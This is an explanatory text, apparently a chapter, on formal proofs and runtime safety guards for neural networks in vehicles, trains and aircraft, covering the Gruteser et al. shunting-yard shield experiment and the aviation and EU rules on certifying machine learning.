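The bound holds for any network, including one swapped in during operation or designed to cause harm. But it adds up the risk from every decision, so with ten decisions a second and a one-in-a-million risk at each, it reaches 3.6% in an hour. The braking guard computes its condition deterministically from $d$ and $v$ alone, so its statistical risk comes only from the sensors and the brakes.

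### Dangers that only the network can see

If radar measures $d$, the guard has information that doesn't depend on the network. If $d$ comes from a network that detects obstacles in camera images, and this network misses a pedestrian, the guard receives the distance to the next object behind the pedestrian and lets the vehicle drive on. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that $d$ is accurate is false.

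Wan and colleagues prove that no guard can make up for poor observation. Suppose that in fog, a road with a pedestrian and an empty road produce nearly the same sensor readings, and no pattern of readings is more than 10 percentage points more likely in one case than in the other. For any guard, the chance of driving on when there is a pedestrian plus the chance of stopping when there is none is at least 90%. A guard that fails to stop for at most 1% of pedestrians would therefore have to stop on at least 89% of empty roads. Only better sensors, or a safe action that suits both cases, such as driving slowly, can avoid this tradeoff.

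Designers usually forbid a guard to use the network's output, because the network's errors could then affect the guard. But a guard can safely use the smaller of the radar's and the network's distance estimates. A network error can then cause unnecessary braking, but it cannot make the guard less cautious than it would be with radar alone. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting safety monitors use the outputs of learned components to improve the system's performance, and derives formal conditions under which this preserves the safety guarantee.

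### A signal detector under a B model

A train that reads signals with a camera has this problem, because a map can record where a signal stands but not what it currently shows. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected a real image-recognition network to a formal B model of a train in a small shunting yard. They had previously verified the train's steering system on the assumption that its perception was always correct, and in this paper they tested what happens when it is wrong.

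The network is a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Two guards monitor different parts of the system:

- **The certificate checker** monitors the network. It takes the part of the image in which the network found a signal and uses conventional image processing to look for expected features, such as contours. If it can't find them, it rejects the detection.
- **The safety shield** monitors the train's movements. It is part of the B model and knows the position of every signal. It ignores signals detected where there should be none, and stops the train if the network detects no signal where there should be one.

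At each step of the simulation, the program picked a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, and gave it to the network. The tool ProB then updated the B model and checked its safety properties. Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination of guards.

| Safety shield | Certificate checker | Distance travelled | Runs without a dangerous situation | False detections | Correct detections |
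|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.4 | 100% | 500 | – |
| No | Not for stop signals | 6.1 | 100% | 500 | – |
| No | Yes | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | No | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | Not for stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | Yes | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

The first two rows look perfect only because the train hardly moved. The network soon reported a stop signal that didn't exist, and the train waited in front of it. Either guard solved this problem, but then the train moved far enough to reach real signals, and some runs became dangerous.

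Of the four combinations in which the train made progress, the shield alone did best, but it still left a dangerous situation in 86 of 500 runs. Adding the checker raised the number to 185. The checker removed every false detection, but also most of the correct ones, including real stop signals. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the checker, the number differed from that of the shield alone by 12 runs, which could be due to chance.

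ProB's records of the runs show how a train can pass a stop signal despite the shield. The network first correctly detects that a signal permits the train to pass, and the signal then changes to stop. The shield no longer intervenes, because the model already contains a detection for this signal. If the network misses the change, or the checker rejects the new detection, the train runs past the stop signal.

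One repair is to let each permission expire quickly and stop the train unless a new image confirms it. This would not help if the network mistook a stop signal for a permission. A radio message from the interlocking would help in that case, because it would provide the state of the signal without a camera.

The 17% of dangerous runs is not an accident rate, because the simulation changed the environment in a quarter of the steps, for example by switching a signal, and such changes are probably far less frequent in a real yard. The images came from recorded videos, and Gruteser and colleagues had not yet simulated real train rides.

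### What a proof contributes to a safety argument

A safety argument is a written case that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. For the vehicle with the braking guard, it needs at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A vehicle that meets the guard's condition can stop in time | Mathematical proof |
| The guard's code computes this condition | Refinement proof, plus evidence about the code generator and processor |
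| The sensors err by at most 5 metres and 0.5 m/s | Tests in rain, fog and darkness |
| The brakes reach 1 m/s² within 1 second | Track tests and maintenance records |
| The network can't command the motor or brakes directly | Inspection of wiring and software |
| Nothing enters the path within the stopping distance | Fences, or limits on where the vehicle may drive |

Proofs support only the first two claims. The last is easy to forget because the formula assumes a stationary obstacle, but a person may step out 30 metres ahead.

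Overarching Properties is one way to organise a safety argument. It requires evidence for three statements: the defined behaviour is what people need, the system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions, and anything else it does is harmless. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this approach to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. A solver's result that a property holds is strong evidence for the second statement, but it can't support the first, because the solver only checks the property it is given.

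The third statement is especially difficult for networks. Aviation software tests normally have to exercise every part of the code, which can expose functions nobody asked for. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so full coverage means nothing. Solvers can help. Cofer reports that the verifier Marabou proved that Boeing's network always turns away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The first result can go into the safety argument, and engineers can use the second to decide what to retrain or what the guard has to catch.

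A proof about a network also needs evidence about the following:

- **Data.** A proved property covers part of the network's task, and tests on data have to support the rest. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, suggests that authorities ask how developers selected, labelled and protected the data and whether they represent real operation.
- **Operating conditions.** The region in the property has to match the conditions in which people will use the system. Checking whether an input lies in a box takes a few comparisons, so a guard can do this at every step and ignore the network outside the verified region.
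- **Hardware.** Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, any change to the computer that runs the network requires a new analysis of which evidence still applies. Rounding alone can make this necessary, as described earlier.
- **Monitoring.** Brakes wear and traffic changes. If the vehicle records its deceleration whenever it brakes, its operator can see the assumption of 1 m/s² begin to fail before an accident does.

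Tools that produce evidence may also need approval. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning favours solvers that produce proof certificates.

### What standards and laws say about formal methods

None of the following documents requires formal verification of a neural network.

| Document | Status | Role of formal methods |
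|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks | Published in 2023 | Its subject, but using the standard is voluntary |
| EN 50716, on railway software | Published in 2023 | Its predecessor, EN 50128, highly recommends them for software but also allows testing |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Issue 02 published, Issue 03 proposed | Permitted as evidence, with details still under study |
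| ED-324 / ARP6983, the joint aviation standard | Draft | Probably permitted, since it sets objectives |
| EU AI Act | In force, with later dates for high-risk systems | Not required |

ISO/IEC (2023) defines four kinds of property (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability), each with a criterion. It also covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. A supplier and a customer can use it to agree on what "robust" means, but following it doesn't prove that a product is safe.

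The recommendation in EN 50128 was written for railway software in general, not for trained networks. A company that wants to rely on it today has to check the tables of techniques in EN 50716 for the integrity level it needs.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but does not prescribe methods. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. It changes both the AI Act and the EU's aviation regulation, according to a draft in Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

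For aviation, Article 108 of the Act works through the aviation regulation, so EASA writes the detailed rules, and it published a first proposal in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA still has to respond to them, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Rule bases may therefore come under the same guidance as networks.

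EASA's most direct statement on formal methods comes from a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace. EASA and Collins applied formal and statistical methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings. Collins contributed the same use case to VNN-COMP. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for key certification objectives. It recommends no particular tool and says that the methods need to scale better. The network only supports maintenance on the ground, so the project did not test whether a proof would be enough for a function that controls an aircraft in flight. EASA announced that the project had identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance", but Bezzecchi and colleagues later described these methods as still being explored for this purpose.

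The joint standard comes from a committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards organisations. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026 as the target. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process because it wants evidence about the finished model, such as how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A robustness proof provides this evidence directly for the region it covers.

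The FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show compliance for one small network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the evidence consists of the network's design, its training data and test results. Approval at this level, where a failure has only minor effects, therefore does not require formal proof.

Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where one has no effect on safety. The first edition of the joint standard goes no higher than level C, and EASA also initially excludes learned components at levels A and B. Adding a guard doesn't automatically lift this restriction, since EASA doesn't allow a network a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system.

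These limits exclude some of the networks for which proofs work best. Cofer argued in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for level A, if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He included ACAS Xu among the functions with a simple operating domain, but a collision-avoidance function is likely to need a higher level than C. Vision networks could qualify for the lower levels, which have less demanding requirements, although solvers can prove far less about them.
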